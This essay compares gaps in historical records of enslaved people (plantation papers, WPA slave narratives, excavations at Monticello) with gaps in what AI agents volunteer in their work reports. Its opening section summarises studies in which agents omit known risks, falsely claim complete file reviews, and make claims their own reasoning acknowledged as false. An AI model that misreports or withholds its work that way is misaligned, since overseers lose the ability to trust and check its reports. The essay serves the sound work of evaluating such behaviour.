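# Documentary silence as a sampling bias in AI evaluation: what is missed when evaluators rely on what a model volunteers

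## What is documentary silence, and what does a model volunteer?

Documentary silence is the absence of real people, events or practices from written records. Historians of slavery and of working life constantly encounter it, because the people they study left few records of their own and literate contemporaries seldom wrote about them. People who test AI systems may have a similar problem. Much of what they learn about a system comes from text it produced, and they can easily miss whatever that text leaves out.

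The main settlement of enslaved field workers on the home farm at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's plantation in Virginia, seems to have been at what archaeologists now call Site 8 in the late 1700s. No known document mentions it, according to *Site 8*, an entry in the Digital Archaeological Archive of Comparative Slavery. Archaeologists found it during a 1997 survey of the grounds. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in another kind of record, an AI agent's progress reports. While repairing Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, the agent worked out that on some sites a user who changed a password and then came back on another device could get a server error instead of an ordinary logout. Its reports did not convey this.

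A historian with only the plantation's papers would not have known to look for the settlement, just as a supervisor with only the agent's reports would not have known to ask about the error. Both cases raise the question of how a reader can estimate what is missing from a record when its producer also decides what goes into it. The comparison still needs testing, since neither archaeologists nor AI evaluators treat it as established. The cases also differ because the agent wrote its own reports, while the people of Site 8 did not write the papers that left them out.

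### Records of people and records of programs

Historical archaeology, roughly as the Society for Historical Archaeology defines it, is the study of the physical remains of societies for which other evidence, usually writing, also survives. An archive here means a body of records kept for their lasting value, such as letters, accounts and minute books. The Society of American Archivists points out in *What Are Archives?* that the word can also mean the institution that keeps them.

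Archivists use a related term, *archival silence*. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary applies it to both accidental and deliberate gaps, and to distorted records as well as missing ones. Documentary silence is narrower and covers only absence. Like Site 8, nearly all the slave quarters on the estate are missing from the documents, according to Monticello.

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in response to an input, called a prompt. An agent is a model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on the web. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines both terms similarly. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool and what to use it on, such as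 a file to open or a test to run. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes another tool call or, when it treats the task as done, a closing message to the user.

The scaffold also records every tool call in a log as it happens. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) base their study of real coding sessions on the contrast between this log and the agent's closing message. The agent writes the message but not the log, so a researcher can check the message against the log.

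An evaluation is a test of an AI system. In the simplest form, described in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by the AI developer Anthropic, the tester gives the system an input and grades the output by a rule. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says in its last message that a flight is booked. A careful grader ignores the message and checks the airline's database for the reservation.

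Some evaluations measure what a model can do, while others measure a disposition, which is the model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, expressed as a rate. Silence is a particular problem when measuring dispositions, because calculating a rate requires counting every occurrence of the behaviour, including those nobody reported.

### Four kinds of evidence about a model

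*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in agents that use tools, gives the example of an agent that should import ten files but imports only eight. With a few invented details, the example can illustrate each kind of evidence an evaluator might have.

| Kind of evidence | Who picks the topic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered account | The model | The closing message announces that the import has finished. |
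| Answer to an open question | The questioner in outline, the model in detail | Asked how the import went, the agent answers that a few files caused trouble. |
| Answer to a specific question | The questioner | Asked whether the ninth file went in, the agent answers that it did not. |
| Trace | Neither | The log holds ten import commands, two of which returned errors. |

A volunteered account is what a model writes about its own behaviour without being asked about it. An elicited account is an answer to a question about that behaviour, whether open or specific. A trace is any record of behaviour that the model did not compose as an account, so the log and the row in the airline's database are both traces.

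Specific questions work well, but the questioner has to know what to ask. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then acknowledged that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported, so the user already had a doubt in every case. The admission is also only the agent's own account of what happened. An agent could in principle agree with an insistent user about a mistake it never made, and only a trace would show whether it had made the mistake.

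Engineers often use "trace" to mean the complete transcript of a session, including everything the model wrote, as does Anthropic. Here the word has a narrower meaning that excludes the closing message. The reasoning that many models write out before they act is a borderline case, because the model composes it, but not as a report to anyone. Whether it counts as part of the trace may matter less in practice than one would expect. Xu and colleagues had another language model answer questions about an agent's work from the record of that work. It scored 92.7% with the full record and 89.0% with the reasoning removed.

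Traces also have gaps. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and counted a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line found only in that file. This establishes that some of the file's text reached the model, but not that the model used it. Archaeology has a similar problem. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Historical Archaeology*, people missing from the documents often owned little, so they can be hard to find in the ground too.

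### Four causes of silence

An account can lack something for quite different reasons, and a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another.

Information is often missing from an agent's reports because nobody asked for it. Xu and colleagues paused each coding session at four points, made an isolated copy of the agent and asked the copy questions about the work so far. The copies scored 93.6%, while a reader who had only the user's instructions and the agent's accumulated reports scored 52.0% on the same questions. The agents could therefore have supplied much of the missing information on request.

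The Django error is an imperfect example because the user had already told the agent to assess remaining risk, though only in general terms and without asking about password changes. Xu and colleagues also don't present their results as evidence that agents suppress risks they have found.

Sometimes the format left no room for the missing information. A closing message of a few sentences cannot list several hundred tool calls, and a form with one box for changed files and one for test results has nowhere to put an abandoned attempt. The structure of a session can also limit what gets reported. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) covers agents that have to keep reporting their stage of progress while they work, and in some of the turns with missing reports, the agent had issued a tool call instead. But lack of space explains only part of the loss. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access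 to the full record rewrite reports at about their original length, readers recovered roughly eight percentage points more, so the original reports could have included more information in the same space.

Some things go unreported because the model does not know them. Here, a model knows something if the information is in the text it is working from or if it gives the right answer when asked. Knowledge can be lost when work runs over several sessions, since an agent that resumes with a fresh context depends on whatever records the earlier sessions left, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes. A model may also not know whether work it delegated was done as reported. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (agents to which it has handed part of the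 job) without verifying them. A model may also lack access to the causes of its own output. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which the reasoning that models wrote down diverged from the process that produced their answers. Asking more questions is unlikely to help in any of these situations, and it may do harm if the model fills the gap with something plausible.

The remaining cause is that the model knows but does not say. This can be entirely innocent. One operator's standing instructions allowed an agent to name the company behind it under in-depth questioning, which, on the reading in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), means that the agent should not otherwise volunteer the name. (It was not very good at this: 134 answers mentioned the company with no such question.)

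In less innocent cases, it can be hard to tell withholding from ignorance. *Trilemma* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that had a task to complete and confidential facts to protect. Thirty of them made false claims, and 21 of the 30 had acknowledged in their written reasoning, before sending the claim, that it was false. After the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions asking for honesty, 28 agents made false claims, but only 12 of those had acknowledged the falsehood beforehand. This acknowledgement is the best available sign that an agent "knew" its claim was false, and it became rarer while the agents' conduct stayed about the same. An evaluator trying to explain a silence would rely on the same sign, although this experiment measured false claims.

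### Omission and false statement

An omission is something that happened but that the account leaves out. A false statement is a claim that the evidence contradicts. In the file-import example, a message reporting that all ten files were imported is false if the log records only eight imports. A message reporting that eight were imported and two failed is accurate and complete. A message that mentions only the eight successes omits the two failures but states nothing false.

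An omission is not necessarily deceptive. *AgentDecept* has the rule "Silence alone is not concealment", and its judges can find concealment only if the model left out a material fact it already knew and the omission was misleading. Most omissions are harmless by that standard. For example, readers don't want a report to list every file an agent opened.

Researchers measure omission in two ways, which can give different results. The omission rate is the share of recorded actions that no claim in the report refers to. Recoverability is how much of what happened a reader can reconstruct from the report. In another Django session, the agent's report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one did. The test counts as mentioned, but when Xu and colleagues asked which scripts the agent had created and what they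 were for, a reader with only the reports could not answer.

The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran show why an evaluator has to count omissions and false statements separately. They sorted incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed to have read everything. These were not purely volunteered accounts, because the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Two of the twelve models make the point:

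| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | False claim of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |

An evaluator who checked only for false claims would conclude that Grok-4.6 was much more reliable than the other model, with 8 false claims against 36. Counting unmentioned gaps as well reverses the order, with 62 misleading reports for Grok-4.6 against 36 for the other model. Which failure matters more also depends on the task. In one of the two test settings in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, missing reports did far more damage than wrong ones, while in the other, wrong values were the main problem.

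A checker can test a false statement by comparing it with the evidence, but to find an omission, the checker needs an independent list of what happened, which someone has to compile from a trace.

Omissions become a statistical problem when they follow a pattern. Sampling bias is the error that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a sample and the analyst does not correct for it. If agents are more likely to mention finished work than failed attempts, anyone who counts failures from their reports will undercount them, and reading more reports of the same kind will not fix this.

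The reporting probability is the chance that an account mentions a behaviour, given that the behaviour occurred. The inclusion probability is the chance that a case enters the sample used to make an estimate. If an evaluator reads only accounts, a behaviour with a low reporting probability also has a low inclusion probability. The excavators of Site 8 made inclusion independent of reporting by digging a randomly chosen square in each block of a grid, so a house could enter their sample whether or not anyone had written about it.

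## Why do written records leave out enslaved and working people?

Owners and their overseers wrote most plantation records, and they wrote them to run a business. Tudor Place, a historic house in Georgetown, Washington, has the papers of the Peter family, who enslaved people there before 1860. According to Tudor Place's *Slavery & the Gap in Archives*, the enslaved people's names survive in account books, diaries, letters and advertisements for runaways. Researchers can use these to learn about prices, labour and parentage. One of the Peters recalled the "good food" that Patty Allen, an enslaved woman, sent into the dining room. Nobody wrote down what Allen liked to eat with her husband on a holiday, or what a woman called Mary-Ann named her daughter.

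The historian Thavolia Glymph lists records in which enslaved people appear in *Paper Tracings in the Spectacularly Boisterous Archive of Slavery* (2025), a presidential address to the American Historical Association. These include bills of sale, records of births, illnesses and deaths, tables of acres planted per worker, and the passes enslaved people had to carry off the plantation. Those who broke the rules also appear in patrol records and in owners' advertisements for runaways. Owners cared about parentage because it determined who owned a child. A Virginia law of 1662 made children enslaved or free according to their mother's status.

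Some facts went unrecorded even though they mattered to the owner. Births affected a planter's future supply of labour, but Caribbean plantation records undercount them, as the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) points out in *Silencing the Past*. Many infants died, so planters and overseers often waited to see whether a baby would live before recording the birth. They did this to make bookkeeping easier, not to hide anything. An infant mortality rate calculated from these books would be too low, because most of the missing babies died.

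A mill's wage book probably has similar limits, since an owner using it to pay people needs to record little more than names, hours and rates. Researchers can also overlook working people because they are studying something else. Westmont (2024), in *Towards a Public Archaeology of the Working Classes*, argues that archaeologists who work with the public have repeatedly overlooked class as a subject in its own right, though they routinely list it with race and gender.

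### Did they have "little need" for writing?

Enslaved people were, in Glymph's words, "legally denied the right to literacy", but they may still have needed writing badly. Whether a patrol let someone through, for example, could depend on a pass. A common explanation, that enslaved and working-class people had little need for written records, is therefore hard to accept for enslaved people.

In History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, an interview from the 1930s, Susan Hamlin, who grew up enslaved in Charleston, South Carolina, described how much a document could matter. Her father had escaped to New York, and his owner eventually signed papers freeing him. When he came back to bury his mother, the owner's family planned to keep him. He asked officials at the city's Work House to sell him, apparently to get away from the family. The officials told him that they had his case on record,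 that they couldn't sell him and that the family couldn't hold him as a slave.

Lucy Buchanan, a free Black woman in South Carolina, needed a document too. Her will of 1831, which Glymph discusses at length, left her son William, who was legally a slave, in the care of a white slaveholder whom she called a friend. The will describes this as the best she could do for him under the state's laws, which had long required newly freed people to leave. Someone else seems to have prepared the document. Her name and the X that stands for her signature are both in type, and Glymph wonders whether Buchanan was even in the room. (A later typed copy of a handwritten will would look the same, so the type may mean little.)

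The phrase may fit free mill workers somewhat better, since no comparable law stopped them from writing. Long hours and little schooling could still have had much the same effect.

### Trouillot's four moments

Trouillot argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when they retrieve facts to write a narrative, and when they later decide what was significant. He illustrates all four with the case of one man.

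Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an African-born slave, probably from the Congo, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. He commanded a rebel camp within months of the uprising of 1791 and rose to colonel in the revolutionary army. In 1802 France sent an expedition with secret orders to restore slavery, and the leading Black officers surrendered and joined it. Sans Souci served with the French for less than a month, then deserted with most of his troops and fought a guerrilla war that neither the French nor his former superiors could put down. Later that year the Black officers changed sides again and took charge of the revolution. Sans Souci refused to serve under them, especially under Henry Christophe, whom he considered a traitor. He eventually agreed to talks, and Christophe's soldiers killed him at a meeting Christophe had asked for.

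The omissions begin when the sources are written. Sans Souci first appears in writing because the rebels captured a minor French official named Gros, who spent one night in Sans Souci's camp. Gros called him "a very bad lot" but gave no details about him or the camp. There is no known picture of Sans Souci, whereas Christophe, who later became king of northern Haiti, commissioned a portrait of himself from a British painter.

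Trouillot illustrates the making of archives with the papers preserved by General Rochambeau, the last commander of the French expedition. They have more than fifty entries on Fressinet, a fairly minor French general, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a French commander would have dealt more with French generals, and Christophe spent longer on the French side than Sans Souci did. But a historian who judged importance by the number of entries would rank Sans Souci last, even though he had forced both armies to change their tactics.

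Even so, historians had enough material to write about Sans Souci. His rank, origins and the outline of his revolt had long been in print, and Trouillot tells the story entirely from memoirs and histories that exist in multiple copies. Yet most earlier writers mentioned him only in passing, often without a rank or a first name. They were describing a war between the French and the colony's Black and mixed-race army, and a man who fought both sides did not fit that story well. Few Haitians could have corrected them in print, because nearly all the early histories were in French, while most Haitians spoke only Creole and could not read.

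About ten years after the killing, Christophe built a palace near the spot and called it Sans Souci, which means "carefree". Later visitors and biographers connected the name with Frederick the Great's palace of the same name at Potsdam, near Berlin. One biographer, Hubert Cole, knew that the man Christophe had murdered was also called Sans Souci, but treated this as a coincidence. Trouillot thinks it more likely that Christophe was ritually absorbing his enemy, and points to a similar story about the founding of Dahomey, the West African kingdom from which many of Christophe's soldiers reportedly came. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Whatever Christophe intended, people now mostly associate the name with the palace rather than the colonel. Many educated Haitians know about him but would rather leave the matter alone, because killings among the revolutionaries spoil the story of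 their victory.

These silences need different remedies. Nobody can now paint Sans Souci from life, but another collection of papers might fill the gaps in Rochambeau's. The neglected facts in the published books needed only a historian willing to use them. Trouillot warns that the four moments are tools for thinking and overlap in practice.

### What happened when someone asked?

Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a Depression-era government program that employed writers, interviewed formerly enslaved people. Yetman, in *An Introduction to the WPA Slave Narratives*, counts more than two thousand interviews from seventeen states. These are elicited accounts in the sense used above for AI models, and they filled a very large gap in the written record. NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina, even claims that without such narratives the only records of slavery would be those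 of white enslavers.

The interviewers did not choose a representative sample. According to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, they reached fewer than two percent of the available former slaves. Most Black Americans over 85 lived in rural areas, but the people interviewed lived overwhelmingly in towns, apparently because the interviewers did. Most of those interviewed had been children or teenagers under slavery and were recalling it more than seventy years later.

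White interviewers conducted about 1,900 of the 2,358 interviews, as Kambhampati (2018) reports in *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, a Yale undergraduate thesis. Some of these interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. The Federal Writers' Project employed only about 106 African Americans, and several Southern states virtually excluded them, according to Notable Folklorists of Color's *The Negro Units and Projects of the Federal Writers' Project*. The interviewees were old and poor, and lived under segregation and the threat of the Ku Klux Klan. Many hoped the interviewer could get them a pension. One interviewee, Martin Jackson, said, "Lots of old slaves closes the door before they tell the truth".

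The historian Paul Escott grouped the answers by the interviewer's race and compared them, using this collection and some earlier interviews from Fisk University. Kambhampati later counted words in 1,463 of the Project's interviews, 286 of them conducted by Black interviewers. The first two rows below come from Escott's comparison.

| Measure | White interviewer | Black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
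| Rated their food under slavery as good | 72% | 46% |
| Expressed an unfavourable view of their former master | 26% | 39% |
| "Whip" and related words per interview, all states | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| The same, Arkansas only | 0.29 | 2.46 |
| "Beat" or "hurt" per interview, all states | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same, Arkansas only | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| "Happy" per interview, all states | 0.17 | 0.12 |

At least one of the whipping averages must be wrong. An average of 2.46 over the 161 Arkansas interviews by Black interviewers gives 396 mentions, but an average of 1.15 over all 286 interviews, which include those 161, gives only 330. The counts for "beat" and "hurt" don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

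Kambhampati analysed Arkansas separately because the race of the interviewers varied so much by state. Black interviewers conducted 46 of the 50 usable interviews in Florida and none of the 177 in North Carolina, so a difference between the states could look like an effect of the interviewer's race. The gap for "beat" and "hurt" was wider in Arkansas alone, which makes that explanation unlikely. If the gap came from longer interviews, which would contain more of every word, "happy" should also have come up more often with Black interviewers, but it came up slightly less often. The significance tests are only illustrative, as Kambhampati says, because the sample was not random.

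The word counts cover what interviewers wrote down, which may differ from what people told them. Some of the Project's writers and editors altered or censored the accounts, and in Texas most of the material they cut offended white ideas of how the races should behave towards each other. Interviewees may therefore have mentioned some of the whippings that are missing from the written accounts. In Trouillot's scheme, fear of a white visitor affects the making of the source, while editing in the state office is closer to the making of the archive.

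Not every topic was equally sensitive. The Library of Congress cites a study by Herman Lantz that found no sign that the interviewer's race affected how people reported their family relationships. So how likely people were to report something seems to have depended on both the topic and the listener. A historian could reasonably trust what the collection records about family relationships while distrusting what it records about how often people were beaten.

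### Susan Hamlin's two interviews

Two of the Project's interviewers, one white and one Black, wrote up separate interviews with Hamlin. She was about a hundred years old and had belonged to Edward Fuller, a bank president.

The white interviewer was Jessie Butler, according to notes on the teaching website History Matters. In Butler's account, *Interview with Ex-Slave*, Hamlin thought she was from the Welfare office, which had helped Hamlin until it closed. Butler did not correct her. When Hamlin mentioned that Fuller had collected the seven dollars a month she earned minding children, Butler asked, "Don't you think that was fair?" Hamlin agreed that it was. She repeatedly called Fuller a good man. When Butler asked how owners treated women who had just given birth, Hamlin answered that owners had to feed and take care of the women if they wanted them to work.

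Hamlin told the Black interviewer that women gave birth at about eight in the morning and had to be back at work by noon. She said that when Fuller's pregnant wife found fault with the washing, Clory, who did the Fullers' laundry, threw her out of the door. Clory was then whipped more severely than anyone else Hamlin ever saw. Hamlin had also seen women hung from a ceiling and whipped to death, and she remembered an owner who sold a woman the morning after she married.

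The two accounts have more in common than this suggests. In both, Fuller did not sell his slaves. Hamlin also told Butler about owners who sold babies while the mothers were out, and how the mothers screamed. But in Butler's version the cruelty always happens in other households, and it does not mention Clory.

The questions in the second interview may also have been leading, in the opposite direction. Hamlin complained to Butler that a man "from de Government" had come about a month earlier, asked whether white people had done this and that, and paid her a dime for "most a book". He may have been the Black interviewer. The Project had issued a common questionnaire, but the Library of Congress notes that interviewers often ignored it. Still, a poor woman had a clear reason to keep Clory's story from a white visitor who might restore her welfare payments. There is less reason to think she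 made it up for the Black interviewer.

In a 1998 community college course in North Carolina, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans claimed that 70 percent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives, based on their own analysis of interviews with former slaves from the 1930s. White interviewers conducted about four-fifths of those interviews, so that figure mostly reflects what old people were willing to tell white visitors at the time.

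### How much of the silence comes from the reader?

Glymph thinks historians have overstated the silence of the archive of slavery, and says that if slaveholders were trying to erase the people they enslaved, they failed miserably. In her account, slaveholders could barely write about themselves without mentioning enslaved people, and they recorded much that did them no credit. During the Civil War, slaveholding women in South Carolina filled letters and diaries with reports about Rose, an enslaved woman who led a rebellion, and celebrated when Confederate scouts killed her. Other records mention fugitives who named themselves "North Star", and a woman in a refugee camp who turned down a job as a servant because she preferred "to do for herself". Glymph also reads slave laws as a record of dispute, arguing that Virginia's legislators would not have needed to rule on the status of enslaved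 women's children in 1662 if nobody had questioned it.

In her address, Glymph also disagrees with Marisa Fuentes, whose book *Dispossessed Lives* (2016) is about enslaved women in Bridgetown, Barbados. Fuentes finds a "crucial glimpse" of lives under slavery in hostile records, but stresses that they give a systematically distorted picture of the women they mention. Glymph accepts this, but worries that historians who concentrate on the distortion will stop short of learning all they can, and so add to the silence. She also finds it inconsistent to say that the archive has silenced enslaved people and then use it to write about them.

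The case of Sans Souci partly supports her, since the facts about him were in print and historians gave them little weight. Some of the Project's interviews do too. Mary Reynolds said that much of what she had seen was "past tellin", and then described people locked in stocks and whipped to death.

But the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Glymph grants that writings by enslaved people are scarce, and nobody on the other side denies that slaveholders wrote about them constantly. Enslaved people are badly underrepresented as authors and much less so as subjects. Even as subjects they appear unevenly, because sales, escapes and rebellions produced paperwork and ordinary evenings usually did not. Careful reading can recover a good deal about Rose, because she frightened people and they wrote about her. It recovers much less about someone who gave the owner no trouble, and nothing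 about a baby who died before the overseer thought the child worth recording.

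## What has excavation shown that the documents did not?

Monticello's staff often call it the best-documented plantation in America. Jefferson and his family recorded the names, birth dates, jobs and family ties of hundreds of enslaved people. If excavation adds much here, it can probably add more at plantations where the owner wrote less.

Site 8, the settlement missing from these papers, is 130 feet from Site 7, where there was an overseer's house that Jefferson mentioned repeatedly. According to DAACS, the Digital Archaeological Archive of Comparative Slavery, Jefferson noted the distance from his door to the house in 1778, used the house in planning a road in 1791, and told a prospective overseer in 1792 how far away he would be living. His surveys even record an old cherry tree nearby. Most of the home farm's enslaved field workers lived on these two sites, but Jefferson was concerned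 with landmarks and overseers, and apparently had no reason to record where the field workers lived.

Excavation can also miss things that the documents record. In the twentieth century, someone digging for earth removed an area of about 60 by 70 feet from Site 7, probably where the overseer's house had stood. Archaeologists have therefore not found the house's remains, though they can place it from Jefferson's papers. They know the houses on Site 8 only from their remains.

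### Finding a site without a map

William Kelso, who led the excavations at Monticello in the 1980s, used a 1796 insurance map to help decide where to dig. Monticello's *Archaeology on Mulberry Row* (2011) describes the results. With the map, he found four slave houses on Mulberry Row, a street of workshops and dwellings beside the mansion. Three of them were under a car park. He also found three that the map didn't show, two of them older than the map and one built after 1809.

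This method worked well, but it kept excavation close to places that somebody had thought worth insuring. Archaeologists first dug at Monticello in 1937. Sixty years later, Neiman and McFaden (1997), in *Current Research at Monticello*, described that summer's work on Site 7 as the first excavation of any of the plantation's farm quarters. Until then, the physical evidence about enslaved people at Monticello came mostly from those who lived and worked near the mansion. Field workers owned noticeably different things, so this was a biased sample.

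The survey that found Sites 7 and 8 began in January 1997 and ignored where Jefferson's papers placed people. The crew dug a hole, called a shovel test pit, every 40 feet on a grid. Each hole is a foot across (Lin and Koch, 2026, *Not All Treasure Hunters*). Most holes contain nothing of interest. Where several neighbouring holes contain pottery or nails, the crew digs more holes closer together to find the edges of the scatter, then opens larger squares inside it.

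The first season turned up fifteen previously unknown sites, five of which had been homes of enslaved farm workers. Monticello's *Plantation Survey* later reported more than 16,000 test pits on the home farm and more than 40 sites, although some of these are Native American or date from after Jefferson's time. More recently, Monticello counted about 26,000 pits and "scores" of sites from Jefferson's time, with only about a third of the property covered.

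The crew digs one test pit, with an area of about 0.785 square feet, for every 1,600 square feet of land, so the survey examines roughly one part in two thousand. The survey works because people scatter rubbish over a much larger area than a house occupies. On a 40-foot grid, any round scatter wider than about 57 feet must include at least one test pit.

A test pit detects a site only if it hits an object. Suppose objects lie at random in the soil, averaging *d* per square foot, and *n* test pits fall inside the scatter. The chance that every pit finds nothing is then e^(−0.785*nd*). With four pits and one object per square foot, the survey would miss the site about 4% of the time. If the residents left only a tenth as many objects, that would rise to about 73%. Real rubbish lies in clumps, which makes a miss more likely, though the crew also uses metal detectors. A regular grid therefore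 removes the bias towards places Jefferson wrote about, but the survey is still biased towards people who owned and broke more things.

The excavators of Site 8 dug one randomly placed five-foot square in each twenty-foot block, which covered a sixteenth of the ground, and added more squares wherever something looked promising. In 2001 one of the random squares cut into a storage pit, which led them to the first house. By the end of 2006 they had identified three houses and a possible fourth. Evaluators can sample logs the same way, by reading randomly chosen ones instead of the ones a report points them to.

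Farmers had ploughed the land from about 1800, and no walls or floors survived. But the excavators recovered peach stones, apple and persimmon seeds, peas, maize and wheat from two of the pits, along with seeds of wild plants that the residents may have encouraged for greens or medicine. The Peter family's papers contain no such detail about what Patty Allen ate at home. Two of the houses also had unusually large storage spaces, and their residents seem to have shared a yard and regularly cleared it of rubbish. DAACS suggests that the two households worked together, perhaps producing food to eat or sell.

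### What were the holes under the floor for?

The houses on Site 8 are visible only because people dug holes beneath them. These subfloor pits are common under slave houses in Virginia, and a single house could have many. It is much harder to establish what the pits were used for than to show that they existed.

In the early 1960s Ivor Noël Hume found four pits under a building at Tutter's Neck, near Williamsburg, and took them for rubbish pits older than the building. The excavators of Carter's Grove, another Virginia plantation, thought in 1970 that the pits there were for tanning hides. They changed their minds after similar pits appeared at places where documents showed that enslaved people had lived. Hatch (2009), in *Bottomless Pits*, traces how archaeologists then overcorrected and began to treat a pit as a sign of enslaved residents. English colonists and Native Americans also stored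 food underground, so this reasoning could become circular. A pit would identify the residents as enslaved, and the site would then count as another example of enslaved people digging pits.

The fullest study is by Samford (2000), in *Power Runs in Many Channels*, who compared the size, shape and position of 103 pits from Virginia. The main explanations are these:

| Proposed use | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
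|---|---|---|
| Source of clay for walls and chimneys | An 1850 farming journal described builders digging clay under the floor | One house at Kingsmill plantation had 20 pits but a timber frame and a brick chimney |
| Root cellar | Frederick Douglass and Booker T. Washington both remembered sweet potatoes in a hole in the cabin floor | The pits were too shallow to keep a steady temperature |
| Hiding place | Charles Grandy, who had been enslaved, described hiding stolen chickens under a trapdoor | Owners knew about the holes and searched them |
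| Safe-deposit box | Pits became rarer as more families were able to live together | Some cluster around the hearth, where everybody went |
| Shrine | Some pits contained unbroken objects in what look like deliberate arrangements | Shrines had no fixed set of objects |

Samford thinks people used different pits for different purposes, and the measurements partly support this. Pits in front of the hearth averaged 1.8 feet deep, compared with 1.2 feet for those in corners, and people rebuilt the hearth pits far more often. In one house at Utopia, a settlement near Williamsburg, residents dug eleven pits near the hearth over about 25 years. Sweet potatoes need warmer and drier storage than most vegetables, so a pit by the fire would have suited them. Soil from two hearth pits at Utopia also suggested food storage, but there were only three samples.

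The safe-deposit explanation comes from Fraser Neiman, who became Monticello's director of archaeology. In his account, owners often housed unrelated people together, and those people had reason to worry about theft. A pit protected belongings because everyone in the house knew whose it was, and anyone digging in someone else's would probably get caught. Once relatives could live together, they had less need for pits. Hatch's count of pits in 116 buildings confirms that they became less common during the 1700s. That decline fits Neiman's explanation, but it also fits the one Hatch prefers, which is enslaved people's growing access to markets. Hatch doubts that people who had lived together for years would have gone on distrusting each other.

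Storage is hard to prove because people normally take their belongings with them. None of the storage pits on Site 8 held stored goods when they were filled in. Archaeologists usually find the rubbish that went into a pit afterwards, and they can learn little from it about the pit's original use.

Samford therefore looked for exceptions. Rubbish swept up from a yard is mostly small fragments, whereas things left in place should be larger and more complete. She measured the objects, counted those that were more than three-quarters intact and looked for groups of them near the floor of a pit. To decide whether each group was a store of belongings or a shrine, she compared it with shrines of the Igbo, a people of what is now south-eastern Nigeria. Traders had brought many Igbo to Virginia as slaves. She argues that people with so few possessions would not have left a good bottle behind by accident,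 though she acknowledges that they might have done so in a fire. They might also have done so if they had to leave suddenly.

The same objects can suggest either safe storage or a shrine. At Southall's Quarter, also in Virginia, one of the three houses had nine pits, and the others had two and one. One of the nine pits contained two unbroken wine bottles, scissors, a pipe, a knife blade, shell and a wig curler. William & Mary's *Subfloor Pits* suggests that the house may have held unrelated people who wanted somewhere safe for their things, as Neiman's theory predicts. It also compares the objects with a probable shrine at Utopia. Nearly half the objects in a pit there were white, a sacred colour in many West African religions, and the soil contained a lot of grape pollen, perhaps from offerings of wine.

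Grape remains alone would be weak evidence, since there were grape seeds among the ordinary food plants on Site 8. The arrangement of the objects is more persuasive. At Eden House in North Carolina, excavators found scissors and a pipe on either side of two complete wine bottles in the north-east corner of a pit. The pit also contained a pair of crossed axe heads, an unusual way to store them. The group of objects at Southall's Quarter was in the north-east corner too. But archaeologists have opened well over a hundred of these pits, and a few could look alike by chance. I'd be more convinced by a successful prediction about the next pit than by another resemblance noticed afterwards.

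A cowrie shell from Monticello raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In Yorktown, a Virginia port, archaeologists found hundreds of unmodified cowries in a rubbish dump on the property of a merchant who imported slaves, which is evidence that the shells were used as money in that trade. The Monticello shell came from a pit under a slave house, and someone had made a hole in its back. Monticello infers that its owner valued it for something other than its use as money. In October 2026 Monticello announced a fresh look at the shell because of new research on cowries in Africa and Virginia, so its interpretation may change. Similarly, a log can show that an agent deleted a file without showing why.

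### What the ground leaves out

Excavation also misses people and things, partly because some materials rot. Igbo carvers made many of their sacred objects from wood, which survives badly in Virginia soil, so a shrine could easily lose its most important pieces. Seeds generally survive only if someone burned them, which makes them better evidence of cooking than of storage, and a stored potato leaves no seeds. Researchers have to look instead for pollen, starch grains and phytoliths, which are microscopic silica particles from plants.

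Excavators miss things too. Kelso's crews on Mulberry Row collected animal bones to learn what enslaved people ate, but they didn't sieve the soil and missed many small bones. As a result, later studies of the diet underestimate fish and small wild mammals. Counting more of the same material would not help, as with the missing infants in the Caribbean plantation books. On Sites 7 and 8 the crew used quarter-inch mesh, which catches more but can still lose tiny beads.

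Another difficulty is that the people who lived in a house may not be the ones who left things there. The Kingsmill house with 20 pits shows how badly this can mislead. Samford divided its pits by when people filled them:

| | Six earlier pits | Fourteen later pits |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in total | 1,540 | 10,935 |
| Objects per pit | 257 | 781 |
| Pottery vessels, at least | 16 | 96 |
| Most common pottery | Coarse earthenware and stoneware | Chinese porcelain and fashionable cream-coloured tableware |

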